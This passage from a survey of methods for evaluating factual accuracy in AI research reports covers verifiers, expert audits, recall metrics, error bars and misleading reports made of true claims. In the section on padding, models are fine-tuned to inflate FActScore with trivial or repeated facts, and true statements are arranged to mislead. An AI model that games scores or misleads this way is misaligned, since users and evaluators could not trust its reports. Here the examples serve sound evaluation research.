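| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 83.8% | 14.8% | 1.4% | 0.03% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 70.2% | 26.1% | 3.3% | 0.40% | 88% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini CLI | 80.0% | 13.4% | 6.4% | 0.23% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Pi | 96.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.62% | 43% |

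DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the highest rate of hallucinated claims of the four models, even though it scored best on grounding. 41.7% of its answers contained at least one hallucinated claim, compared with 0.9% of GPT-6 Astra's. DeepSeek's answers were also about four times as long, so each had more chances to include an error.

Many of the true but ungrounded claims probably came from what the models had learned in training. Averaged over all 18 systems, such claims made up 36% of the answers at the two simpler levels of question and 13% to 16% at the two harder levels, where an agent needs to search more. Gaps in the records of what the systems had read also add to the number of ungrounded claims. The evaluators had only a partial record for Seed-2.1-pro, and less than 1% of its claims were grounded.

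A missing source is a fault in a research report even if the claim is true. The reader can't check the claim without redoing the research, and an agent that answers from memory will sometimes be out of date. But a missing source is a different fault from a false statement, and an evaluator who counts the two as one will misjudge which systems make things up.

### Testing experts with hidden claims

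All of these methods assume that someone can tell whether a verdict is right. Evaluators usually treat expert judgments as correct, and *DeepFact* tested whether those judgments are reliable. The researchers recruited PhD students in fields such as control theory, public health and education, all with first-author publications in their areas. Each expert wrote six research questions, received reports on them from three deep research tools, and chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. They then judged 40 claims per report, selected to favour claims central to the report or already doubted by an AI verifier.

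About a quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. The researchers made most of these by taking a real sentence from a report and adding an error, such as a misattributed citation, a reversed cause and effect, or a missing qualifier. The supported test claims were narrow statements that the researchers had confirmed against the cited source. Unsupported claims outnumbered supported ones by about four to one, and 120 of the 143 test claims in the final test set had planted errors. The experts knew that there were hidden tests and that they had to pass them to receive full pay.

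Working alone, the experts judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. About 80% of those claims contained errors, so rejecting every claim unread would have scored higher. The experts' main weakness was therefore accepting claims that contained errors. Most ordinary claims are supported, so 60.8% isn't an estimate of the experts' accuracy on them. There were also probably only about five experts, since there were fifteen reports at three per expert.

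The researchers then applied a procedure they call Audit-then-Score. Wherever an AI verifier's answer differs from the current one, experts review the verifier's evidence and decide whether to revise the current answer. The researchers then score the verifier against the revised answers. They did this with three successively stronger verifiers, and the experts' accuracy on the test claims rose to 80.4%, 85.3% and finally 90.9%.

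The published percentages for the first audit correspond to these numbers of claims:

| Expert alone | AI verifier | Expert after the audit | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |

The experts were right on 87 of the 143 claims, the AI was right on 104, and together they were right on 115. Experts who were wrong accepted a correct verdict from the AI in 32 of 40 cases, and experts who were right rejected an incorrect one in 19 of 23. This is fairly good evidence that they were weighing the arguments rather than deferring to the AI. A second look didn't help by itself, since the experts corrected none of the 16 claims that both they and the AI had gotten wrong.

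Auditing also takes less work as it goes on. In the test set, 621 claims needed expert attention at first, then 361, 247 and 182 in the three audits. The first round took 65.5% of the experts' time. In a simulation, final accuracy fell from 90.9% to 89.5% when the experts reviewed a random three-quarters of the disagreements, and to 76.2% when they reviewed a quarter.

### How accurate automatic verifiers are

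The researchers used the audited answers as a benchmark for automatic verifiers, merging "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into "unsupported". They compared older methods, namely VeriScore, SAFE and the similar FactCheck-GPT and FIRE. FIRE keeps searching until it is confident. GPT-Researcher is a general research agent that the researchers turned into a verifier.

*DeepFact* also introduces a verifier, DeepFact-Eval, which reads the whole report to interpret each claim in context. It then writes several search queries, retrieves up to 40 documents and summarizes them. To recover facts that the summaries left out, it queries each document with detailed follow-up questions. If the evidence is still insufficient, it repeats the process once before giving a verdict with reasons.

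To judge the results, one needs to know how many of the claims were supported. The results table doesn't say, but its other figures imply an answer. Let $A$ be a verifier's accuracy, $R$ the share of supported claims that it accepts, $P$ the share of its accepted claims that are supported, and $s$ the share of all claims that are supported. A verifier's errors are the supported claims it rejects, $s(1-R)$, and the unsupported claims it accepts, $sR(1/P-1)$. These add up to $1-A$, so

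$$s = \frac{1-A}{1 + R/P - 2R}.$$

For SAFE, with an accuracy of 0.559, $P$ of 0.763 and $R$ of 0.406, this gives 0.441 / 0.720, or 61%. The figures for every other verifier except SmolAgents, a general-purpose agent, give between 61% and 63%. SmolAgents' published figures imply 41%, so at least one of those figures is probably wrong. The benchmark's description of its claims gives an estimate of 59%.

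A verifier that always answered "supported" would therefore be right about 61% of the time. The last column of the table follows from the same figures.

| Verifier | Accuracy | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "supported" | about 61% | 100% | 0% |
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% | about 77% |
| FactCheck-GPT | 55.0% | 51.2% | about 61% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | about 80% |
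| FIRE | 58.5% | 58.3% | about 59% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | about 22% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 88.2% | about 76% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 91.9% | about 80% |

All four older methods did worse than accepting every claim, although FIRE came within a point of the lower estimate for that baseline. SAFE and VeriScore rejected most of the unsupported claims but also most of the supported ones, largely because they treat a failed search as a reason to reject. GPT-Researcher made the opposite mistake and accepted almost anything on a related topic. Giving it a bigger search budget didn't help. DeepFact-Eval was the only method that handled both kinds of claims reasonably well.

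The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods. They check atomic facts, while the benchmark evaluates whole sentences, so the researchers marked a sentence as unsupported if a method judged any of its facts unsupported. A few mistakes on atomic facts can therefore cause many correct sentences to be marked as unsupported.

The benchmark's answer key may also favour DeepFact-Eval, because two of the three audits that shaped it used DeepFact-Eval's own verdicts. Where the experts accepted DeepFact-Eval's arguments, the key moved closer to its verdicts. The researchers recognize that repeated updates can tune a benchmark to a verifier's style, and they plan to have experts recheck the benchmark.

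The hidden test claims are less vulnerable to this problem, because their answers were fixed in advance. Results on other datasets also help. DeepFact-Eval agreed with 84.6% of the SciFact labels, and the researchers estimate its accuracy at 94.7% after allowing for mistakes in the labels. For example, SciFact labels as true the claim that the gene CHEK2 isn't associated with breast cancer. The supporting study found no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but it also reported a rare mutation that appeared to double the risk. On ExpertQA, a set of AI answers to experts' questions, DeepFact-Eval disagreed with the labels 45% of the time. When experts rejudged 30 of those disagreements without seeing either verdict, they sided with DeepFact-Eval in 28. The results on both datasets are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers re-examined only the disagreements and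 would have missed any claim that DeepFact-Eval and the dataset both got wrong.

More recent models may have narrowed the gap between automatic verifiers and experts. The auditor in *AgenticFinBench*, which runs on DeepSeek V4 Flash, matched the experts' final verdict on 91.6% of 1,372 ungrounded claims, while two experts working independently agreed on 90.3%. The auditor matched the experts 92.3% of the time on whether a claim was grounded. Financial claims may be easier to settle than the scientific ones in *DeepFact*, since many concern a published price or a company's accounts.

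### What verification costs

With GPT-4.1, DeepFact-Eval costs $1.16 per claim and processes about half a million tokens (words or parts of words) for each one. A cheaper version checks related claims together so that it can reuse searches and documents. Checking claims in groups of ten lowers the cost to $0.21 per claim and accuracy to 76.3%.

| For a report with 200 claims | One claim at a time | Groups of ten |
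|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $232 | $42 |
| Expected wrong verdicts | about 33 | about 47 |
| Unsupported claims rejected | about 76% | about 56% |

The extra $190 avoids about 14 wrong verdicts, at roughly $13 each. That seems worth paying to check the claim that the drug cut migraine days by 30%, but not to check the year of the trial. Grouping claims lowers accuracy mostly because more unsupported claims are accepted, which is the worse error if the purpose is to find mistakes.

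Human checking costs more than AI checking. The *DeepFact* benchmark took over 400 hours of expert work for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim across all rounds. At the experts' average pay of $30 an hour, that is about $13 per claim, or $2,500 for a 200-claim report. The AI cost figures use prices from December 2025 and a model that was already old by then, so AI checking of the same accuracy probably costs less now.

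### Why so many rejections are mistakes

A verifier can be right about most claims and still be wrong about a large share of those it rejects. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* gives an example from its audit, where 235 of the verifier's 606 rejections were errors. The verifier, GPT-4.1 mini, judged each claim from only five passages of the guidelines.

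The verifier accepted about 14,300 claims, so those 235 mistaken rejections were less than 2% of everything it judged. They still made up 39% of its rejections because false claims were also rare. This share rises as reports become more accurate, because there are fewer real errors to find and just as many chances to reject a correct claim. An evaluator who knows the verifier's error rates can partly correct the final score for this.

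The verifier also missed errors. A physician reviewed 100 of the accepted claims without seeing the AI verdicts and found five that were wrong. All five were small deviations, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline says 170. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were false, or about 450 claims. The estimate is uncertain and could be anywhere from 95 to 963, but the verifier probably missed more errors than the 284 it caught.

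Better retrieval made the verifier's rejections slightly more accurate. When it could search all four guidelines, 46.8% of its rejections were correct. Restricting the search to the relevant section of the right guideline raised this to 50.6%.

Repeating the whole process helped more. A single run flagged between 36% and 41% of the 59 distinct errors that the physician confirmed, while three runs together flagged between 71% and 80%. The researchers attribute the difference to randomness in the models. But each run started with a newly written answer that might not have contained the same error, so some of the difference must come from the answers rather than the verifier.

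The researchers also had a stronger model, GPT-5.4, judge the same claims. It upheld 234 of the 284 correct rejections but also repeated 113 of the 235 mistaken ones. Counting only the claims that both models rejected would have raised the share of correct rejections from 47% to 61%, but it would have missed 50 real errors. GPT-5.4 wasn't a fully independent judge, since it had written the original answers and used the same passages as the first verifier.

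Disagreement between the two models was most useful for choosing which claims a person should check. GPT-5.4 disputed 11 claims in a sample of 300 that the first verifier had accepted. The physician found 3 of those 11 were wrong, compared with 2 of 89 claims on which the models agreed.

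## Turning verdicts into a score

Factual precision doesn't measure what a report leaves out. If the tool in the migraine example had written only its first sentence, on the year and enrolment of the Halden trial, its score would have risen from 67% to 100%, but the reader would have learned nothing about whether the drug works.

An evaluator can combine precision across several reports by averaging their scores or by pooling their claims. Suppose one report has 20 claims, all true, and another has 80, of which 60 are true. The average score is 87.5%, but 80% of the pooled claims are true. FActScore and *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) both average over responses, which gives every question equal weight, while pooling gives long reports more influence.

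### Rewarding coverage as well as accuracy

An evaluator can also measure factual recall, the share of the facts a report should contain that it does contain. The difficulty is that nobody has a complete list of those facts. SAFE's designers got around this by setting a target number of supported claims, $K$. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains $K$ as the number of supported claims up to which a user cares about recall. If a report has $N$ claims and $S$ of them are supported, then

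$$P = \frac{S}{N}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P + R_K}.$$

The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a report needs both to be high to do well. If no claim is supported, the score is zero.

In *DeepResearchEval*, DeepSeek's tool (76.4%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro's (76.6%) had almost the same precision, but DeepSeek's reports averaged about 25 checkable statements while Gemini's averaged 87. The table treats each tool's average report as typical.

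| Target $K$ | DeepSeek (about 19 supported) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (about 67 supported) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

The evaluator's choice of $K$ determines whether the two tools' scores are nearly tied or far apart. Song and colleagues set $K$ to the median number of claims in all the tested models' responses for a type of question, so adding a wordy model to the comparison can lower the scores of the others. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, call such targets brittle because the right number of facts depends on the question and the level of detail the user wants. A more basic problem is that any supported claim counts towards $K$, so forty true statements about the history of migraine would raise the score of a report on the new drug as much as forty about the drug.

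Jafari and colleagues build a list of expected facts instead. They retrieve documents on the question, extract facts from them and merge duplicates. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and for how central it is to the topic. The two ratings combine into an importance score, $\text{imp}(f)$, and recall becomes

$$\text{Rec}^w = \frac{\sum_{f \text{ covered}} \text{imp}(f)}{\sum_{f} \text{imp}(f)}.$$

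Suppose the list for the migraine question has four facts: the 8% fall across all participants (importance 1), the 30% fall in patients with chronic migraine (0.75), the enrolment (0.5) and the year (0.25). The report covers only the last two. Its unweighted recall is 50%, but its weighted recall is 0.75 out of 2.5, or 30%.

Jafari and colleagues tested six models, most of them small, and concluded that models have substantially higher precision than recall. This holds for their biography prompts and for a mixed set called LongForm, where GPT-4o mini had a precision of 33.4% and a recall of 7.2%. But on LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics, three of the six models had higher recall than precision. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the highest recall there, 44.4%, and the lowest precision, 28.6%. It made about eight claims for every fact on the list. GPT-4o mini reached almost the same recall,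 42.6%, with about five claims per fact and a precision of 38.6%, so a model doesn't have to write at great length to cover the facts.

The absolute figures may be unreliable. Precision on the biographies was only 6% to 14%, far below what FActScore found for much older models. Most of the failed claims were unsupported rather than contradicted, so the retrieved documents probably didn't cover enough. The expected facts, which averaged only 7 to 11 per question, came from the same documents, so leaving out a fact that the documents lack can't count as an omission.

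### False claims and flawed reports

Even when a high share of claims are true, almost every report may contain an error. If 95% of claims are true and errors are independent, a 100-claim report has a $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%, chance of being error-free. For half of such reports to be error-free, 99.3% of claims would have to be true.

Errors aren't independent, though. A tool that misreads its main source will probably get several claims wrong in the same report. Statisticians measure this clustering with a within-report correlation, which is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if every report is either entirely true or entirely false. With a correlation of 0.1 and 95% of claims still true, a standard model of clustered errors (the beta-binomial) predicts that about 31% of the 100-claim reports would be wholly true. An evaluator therefore can't work out the share of flawed reports from the share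 of false claims, and has to measure both.

OpenAI did this for chatbot answers when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. The first three columns below come from OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. The last column is a rough calculation of how many responses would contain at least one wrong claim if errors were independent.

| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major wrong claim | Correct claims per response | Responses with any wrong claim, if independent |
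|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 29% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 70% |
| GPT-5 Main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 66% |

The large gap between the second and last columns means that most wrong claims were minor, that they clustered in a few responses, or both. The two published rates also rank o3 and GPT-4o differently. o3 had a slightly smaller share of wrong claims but a larger share of responses with a major error, perhaps partly because it made more claims per response.

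The two rates can also improve by different amounts. According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.4, quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up*, the model's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, but its full responses were only 18% less likely to contain any error. The prompts came from conversations in which users had flagged factual mistakes. If errors were independent and responses stayed the same length, these figures would fit a fall from about 79% of responses with an error to about 65%. Removing a third of the errors leaves many responses flawed when most contain more than one error.

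More recent system cards, the safety documents that laboratories publish with new models, give less detail. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) report how often a response contains any error and how often it repeats the specific error a user had flagged, but neither gives an error rate per claim. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5, and that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer than Sol. OpenAI warns against reading the results as error rates in ordinary use, because the tests use conversations that had already gone wrong. Without a count of claims, it is also hard to tell whether a model improved by being more accurate or by saying less.

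Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview uses a third unit, the question. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of that card, reports that the model answered 60.1% of a set of hard short-answer questions correctly and 12.9% with "unsure", which leaves 27% wrong. That rate helps in judging what a model knows and whether it admits ignorance, but it isn't a good guide to a research report, where the tool chooses which claims to make and can look them up.

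### Giving some errors more weight

All these rates treat a wrong publication year like a wrong drug dose. *VETSCORE* weights each claim in a veterinary answer by the harm it could do. A language model rates every claim from 1, for no clinical consequence, to 5, for direct harm to a patient. It has to imagine that the claim is wrong and that a vet acts on it, whether or not the claim is in fact wrong. If $w_j$ is the rating of claim $j$, and $v_j$ is 1 when the cited excerpts support the claim and 0 when they don't, the score is

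$$S = 1 - \frac{\sum_j w_j^{\,p}(1 - v_j)}{\sum_j w_j^{\,p}}, \qquad p = 2.426.$$

Kartáč and colleagues chose the exponent so that, if a text had the same number of claims at each level, the claims rated 5 would carry half the total weight. With this exponent, a claim rated 5 counts about 50 times as much as one rated 1.

In the migraine passage, suppose the year is rated 1, the enrolment 2 and the 30% reduction 4. The weights are 1, 5.4 and 28.9, and only the first two claims are supported, so the score falls from 67% to 18%. If the 30% claim were rated 3 instead, the score would be 31%. This matters because people don't agree closely on harm. The veterinary annotators' agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.467 on the harm ratings and 0.623 on whether the excerpts supported a claim. Kartáč and colleagues found that the annotators differed mostly because some consistently gave higher ratings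 than others, which an evaluator can adjust for.

With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge, weighting raised the correlation with experts from 0.683 to 0.750 when the score was the total amount of unsupported harm in a passage. It made no clear difference when the score was a fraction, as in the formula above (0.776 with weighting and 0.787 without). The researchers calculated the experts' scores with the same weights, so an unweighted total was always likely to match them less well. The evidence for listing the claims is stronger. When the researchers asked the same model for a risk-adjusted score in one step, without listing the claims, the correlation was only 0.452.

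A simpler approach is to count only major errors. In *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a short summary of a published research paper, along with its figures, tables, references and any available code, and asked them to write the full paper. A language model compared each claim in the agent's paper with the original, and a second AI agent rechecked the apparent contradictions. Major errors include wrong numbers, fabricated results and incorrect descriptions of the method. Minor errors include imprecise wording and overly strong generalizations.

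| Agent and model | Major errors per paper | Presentation (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5 | 10.2 | 3.26 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 3.0 | 3.59 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4 | 12.0 | 3.49 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 10.4 | 3.86 |

The best-presented papers had more than three times as many major errors as the most accurate ones, and a score that combined presentation and accuracy could easily hide this. On 12 of the papers, a longer summary cut Sonnet 4.6's errors from 9.8 to 2.3, so many of the errors probably came from filling gaps in the information. Miyai and colleagues checked 97 of the flagged errors by hand and found that 96% were genuine. They didn't look for errors the system had missed, so the true counts could be higher.

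Whether an error counts can depend on whether it is classed as major or minor. The migraine claim gives a wrong number for the trial as a whole, which would make it a major error. But a judge could also say it overgeneralizes a result for some patients, which would make it minor and remove it from the count.

A third scheme, from a draft protocol for counting "microlies", applies to statements that are partly true. It gives each statement a degree of falsity between 0 and 1 and raises it to the fourth power. A plain falsehood scores 1. Four statements that are each 75% true have a falsity of 0.25, and together they score $4 \times 0.25^4$, or about 0.016. Adding up the falsity without the fourth power would make the two cases equal, but under this rule the plain falsehood counts 64 times as much as the four statements together. The fourth power was a best guess from a few examples. It makes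 the score depend heavily on how false a judge considers a claim. The 30% figure would add 0.06 if the judge called it half false and 0.66 if the judge called it 90% false. The rule also adds little to the score of a report that slightly distorts many statements.

### Padding a report with easy claims

*FactReasoner* (2025) notes that the formulas for precision and recall assume that claims don't overlap or conflict. Repeating a true claim in different words breaks that assumption and raises the score. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a biography that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times and has perfect precision.

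To see how much trivial or repeated facts could raise a FActScore, they fine-tuned two language models to write biographies full of one or the other. Mistral 7B's ordinary biographies scored 54.0%, its trivial ones 83.0% and its repetitive ones 78.0%. GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, reached 82.2% with trivial facts. In another test, they made about half of the supported claims in a set of biographies false and then added trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals.

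Their filter, CORE, runs after claim extraction and before verification. It selects the set of claims with the highest total weight, subject to two conditions:

- No selected claim may imply another selected claim.
- The text the claims came from must imply at least a set share of them.

The weight of a claim reflects how surprising it is. The evaluator lists statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists" or "this person is famous", and a model estimates the probability of the claim given each one. The weight is

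$$w(c) = \min_{h} \left[-\log p(c \mid h)\right],$$

where $h$ ranges over the trivial statements. A claim that follows from any of them has a weight close to zero, and the filter drops it. If a text yields both "Michael Collins was a pilot" and "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969", the filter keeps the longer claim, because it implies the shorter one and is harder to guess.

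| Biographies, scored with FActScore | Without CORE | With CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, trivial facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |

CORE would also undo some of the inflation that comes from splitting claims too finely. Splitting the factual part of the migraine passage into seven claims raised its score to 86%. Two of those claims, that the trial enrolled people and that the drug cut migraine days, follow from the claims that give the numbers. With those two removed, four of the remaining five claims are true, and the score falls to 80%. It doesn't return to 67% because CORE can't rejoin the claims about age, condition and number that a coarser method would have kept together.

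Filtering also has drawbacks. On medical questions, CORE lowered the score of Mistral's ordinary answers from 83.4% to 71.3%, a much bigger change than for the biographies. Kartáč and colleagues cite a study in which CORE often omitted claims from medical texts, and they decided against filtering because a dropped claim might be a dangerous one. In a research report, most repetition is harmless, since the summary and conclusion restate the main findings. Removing duplicates before counting still makes sense, because otherwise an error in the main finding could count three times and an error in a detail only once.

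### How large the error bars should be

Clustering affects the uncertainty of a score as well as the share of flawed reports. Take ten reports with 40 claims each, of which 85% are true. If the 400 claims were independent, the standard error would be 1.8 percentage points. With $n$ reports, $m$ claims in each, a share $p$ of true claims and a within-report correlation $\rho$, the correct formula is

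$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{nm}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr]}.$$

If $\rho$ is 0.1, the term in brackets is $1 + 39 \times 0.1 = 4.9$, and the standard error is about 4.0 points. The 400 claims carry as much information as about 82 independent ones. The rough 95% interval widens from 81.5%–88.5% to 77%–93%. Two tools tested on separate sets of ten such reports could differ by ten points by chance alone.

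Checking more claims in the same reports hardly helps, as the same formula shows.

| Reports | Claims checked per report | Total claims | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 400 | 4.0 points |
| 10 | 80 | 800 | 3.8 points |
| 20 | 40 | 800 | 2.8 points |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 2.5 points |

An evaluator who can collect only 400 verdicts should therefore check ten randomly chosen claims in each of 40 reports rather than every claim in ten reports. The correlation of 0.1 is only an example, and the real value will vary with the tool and the topic.

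Evaluators can also estimate the uncertainty without knowing the correlation, by resampling whole documents. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares reviews of 82 scientific papers, draws 82 papers at random with replacement, recalculates the result and repeats this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. Each draw keeps all the data from a paper together, so the interval reflects any correlation within papers.

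### Correcting for the verifier's mistakes

More data can't fix a verifier that is systematically too strict or too lenient. Let $\theta$ be the true share of true claims, $q_1$ the share of true claims the verifier accepts, and $q_0$ the share of false claims it rejects. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the share of claims that the verifier will accept as

$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta).$$

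Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of a tool's claims are true, and that the verifier accepts 88% of true claims and rejects 80% of false ones. The verifier correctly accepts $0.88 \times 0.90 = 79.2\%$ of all claims and mistakenly accepts another $0.20 \times 0.10 = 2.0\%$. The observed rate is therefore 81.2%, almost nine points below the true rate.

Solving the equation for $\theta$ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen proposed in 1978, and that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for AI judges:

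$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.812 + 0.80 - 1}{0.80 + 0.88 - 1} = \frac{0.612}{0.68} = 0.90.$$

Verifier error also shrinks the measured differences between tools. If a second tool's claims were 95% true, the same verifier would accept 84.6% of them, so a real gap of 5 points would be measured as 3.4.

An evaluator must estimate $q_1$ and $q_0$ from a calibration set, a sample of claims that people have also judged. With 100 true claims in that set, the estimate that the verifier accepts 88% of true claims has a standard error of about 3 points. If the actual rate is 84%, the corrected score should be 96%, and if it is 92%, the score should be 85%. The uncertainty from a small calibration set can therefore be as large as the original bias.

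The correction also becomes unstable when the verifier is weak, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out, because the denominator is then close to zero. Dividing by 0.68 makes the sampling error in the observed rate about 1.5 times as large. On the *DeepFact* benchmark, VeriScore accepted 37% of supported claims and rejected about 77% of unsupported ones. With those results, the denominator would be 0.14 and the error about seven times as large, so the corrected score would be imprecise.

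An alternative called PPI++ starts from the human verdicts:

$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y}_{\text{cal}} + \lambda\,(\hat{p}_{\text{test}} - \hat{p}_{\text{cal}}).$$

Here $\bar{Y}_{\text{cal}}$ is the share of calibration claims that people judged true, and the two $\hat{p}$ terms are the shares that the verifier accepted in the full set and in the calibration set. Suppose people judged 90% of the calibration claims true, and the verifier accepted 83% of them but only 81.2% of the full set. The full set seems slightly worse than the calibration set, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ the estimate falls to 89.1%. The evaluator chooses $\lambda$ to minimize the variance. If the verifier is uninformative, a value near zero largely removes its effect on the estimate.

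PPI++ needs human verdicts on claims from the tool being scored. An evaluator can calibrate Rogan and Gladen's correction once and reuse it for other tools, but only if the verifier makes errors at the same rates on all of them. That probably doesn't hold for research reports, because an invented web page is easier to catch than a dropped qualifier. A verifier could reject most of the false claims from a tool that invents pages and accept most of those from a tool that drops qualifiers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* relies on a similar assumption when it applies error rates from 164 human-checked pairs of review comments to 65,704 pairs.

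### Whether experts agree with the scores

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, tested how well automatic scores match the judgment of experts. They used ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of computer science questions that averages four measures:

- **Answer recall:** the share of necessary points that the report covers.
- **Answer relevance:** the share of paragraphs that address the question.
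- **Citation precision:** the share of citations that support their claims.
- **Citation recall:** the share of claims that their citations fully support, which is the closest of the four to factual precision.

Five experts read reports from six tools, three at a time, and ranked them by overall quality. The benchmark's score matched an expert's ranking on 51.6% of pairs of reports. Ties were allowed, so each pair had three possible outcomes rather than two. Two experts agreed with each other on only 55.0% of pairs, which leaves little room for any score to do better. Six other AI judges or judge settings gave similar results.

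The scores agreed with experts more closely when ranking tools than when ranking individual reports. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, agreement was 0.40 for the tools' average scores and 0.25 for single reports. Leaving out one tool, Elicit, raised the agreement for tools to 0.70. Hwang and colleagues suspect that experts liked Elicit's reports less because the researchers had reformatted them. With only six tools, one unusual case can change the result a lot.

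Experts agreed with the benchmark more often when both judged the same thing. Among experts working near their own field, answer recall matched their overall preference on 25.0% of pairs but their own rating of coverage on 58.3%. For citations, the experts at first chose which claims to check, and agreement was between 50% and 63%, depending on the measure and how well they knew the topic. When the researchers gave the experts and the AI judge the same claims, agreement rose to 69% for citation recall and 75% for citation precision. Part of the original disagreement therefore came from checking different claims, not from differing over whether the sources supported them. The AI judge was usually more lenient than the experts.

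Agreement between people and the combined measures fell from 66.7% to 58.7% when experts wrote questions about their own research and judged the answers. Experts also valued different things. One expert's rankings followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims. A factual score may therefore be accurate and still fail to predict which report an expert prefers, so a fairer test is whether experts reach the same verdicts on the same claims.

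## Misleading reports made of supported claims

A report can leave its reader with a false belief even if every sentence in it passes a check. The migraine passage needs only small changes to become an example:

> The 2024 Halden trial enrolled 412 adults with migraine. Among participants with chronic migraine, the drug cut monthly migraine days by 30%. Doctors can now prescribe it as a first treatment.

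Suppose regulators have approved the drug for that use, so that the last sentence is true. Factual precision is now 100%, up from 67%. But a reader who doesn't know that chronic migraine is a specific diagnosis may take it to mean any long-lasting migraine, and conclude that the 30% describes most of the 412 participants. It describes 120 of them, and the passage leaves out the 8% fall across the whole trial. If both figures are averages of each patient's percentage change, the reduction among the other 292 patients was

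$$\frac{412 \times 8\% - 120 \times 30\%}{292} \approx -1\%,$$

which means they had slightly more migraine days than before.

### Four kinds of error

| Error | What goes wrong | Example from the migraine report |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The report leaves out a fact that would change the reader's conclusion | The 8% result is missing |
| False implication | True statements suggest something false through their wording or order | The 30% comes straight after the 412, as if it applied to all of them |
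| Unsupported inference | The report encourages a conclusion that its evidence doesn't justify | The approval comes straight after the 30%, as if the trial had shown that the drug was a good first choice |
| Overstated scope or certainty | A conclusion goes further than the evidence that partly supports it | A summary states that the drug "works for migraine" |

Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence warrants, whether or not its individual statements are true. One social media post in the study accurately reported changes in a US poverty measure under Presidents Trump and Biden. It encouraged readers to credit Trump's policies for the fall and blame Biden's for the rise, but gave little attention to the pandemic and temporary relief programmes that also affected the figures.

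Fact-checkers have long dealt with this problem. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) notes that many claims are correct but misleading without extra context, and that much of a fact-checker's job is to explain a claim rather than label it true or false.

A judge needs to know what is missing to recognize an omission. In *AuditFraudBench* (2026), annotators judge passages from company filings with access to records of the later enforcement cases. These records let them identify a passage as misleading if, for example, it attributes a company's growth to customer demand without mentioning that the company had recorded sales too early. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) judges news previews against the full article. An evaluator of a research report usually has no such reference, and a recall score reveals an omission only if the missing fact is on the list of expected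 facts.

### True statements, false account

A text can also mislead by combining true statements wrongly. Chiang and Lee (2024) found in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* that language models sometimes merge facts about different people or things with the same name into one paragraph. Each fact is verifiable, so FActScore rates the paragraph too highly. When they changed the metric to handle ambiguous names, the scores of four open models dropped by over 10%.

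*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) tests what happens when only the order of events is wrong. In one story, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. The deceptive version mentions her going out with John first, which makes this seem to have provoked the violence.

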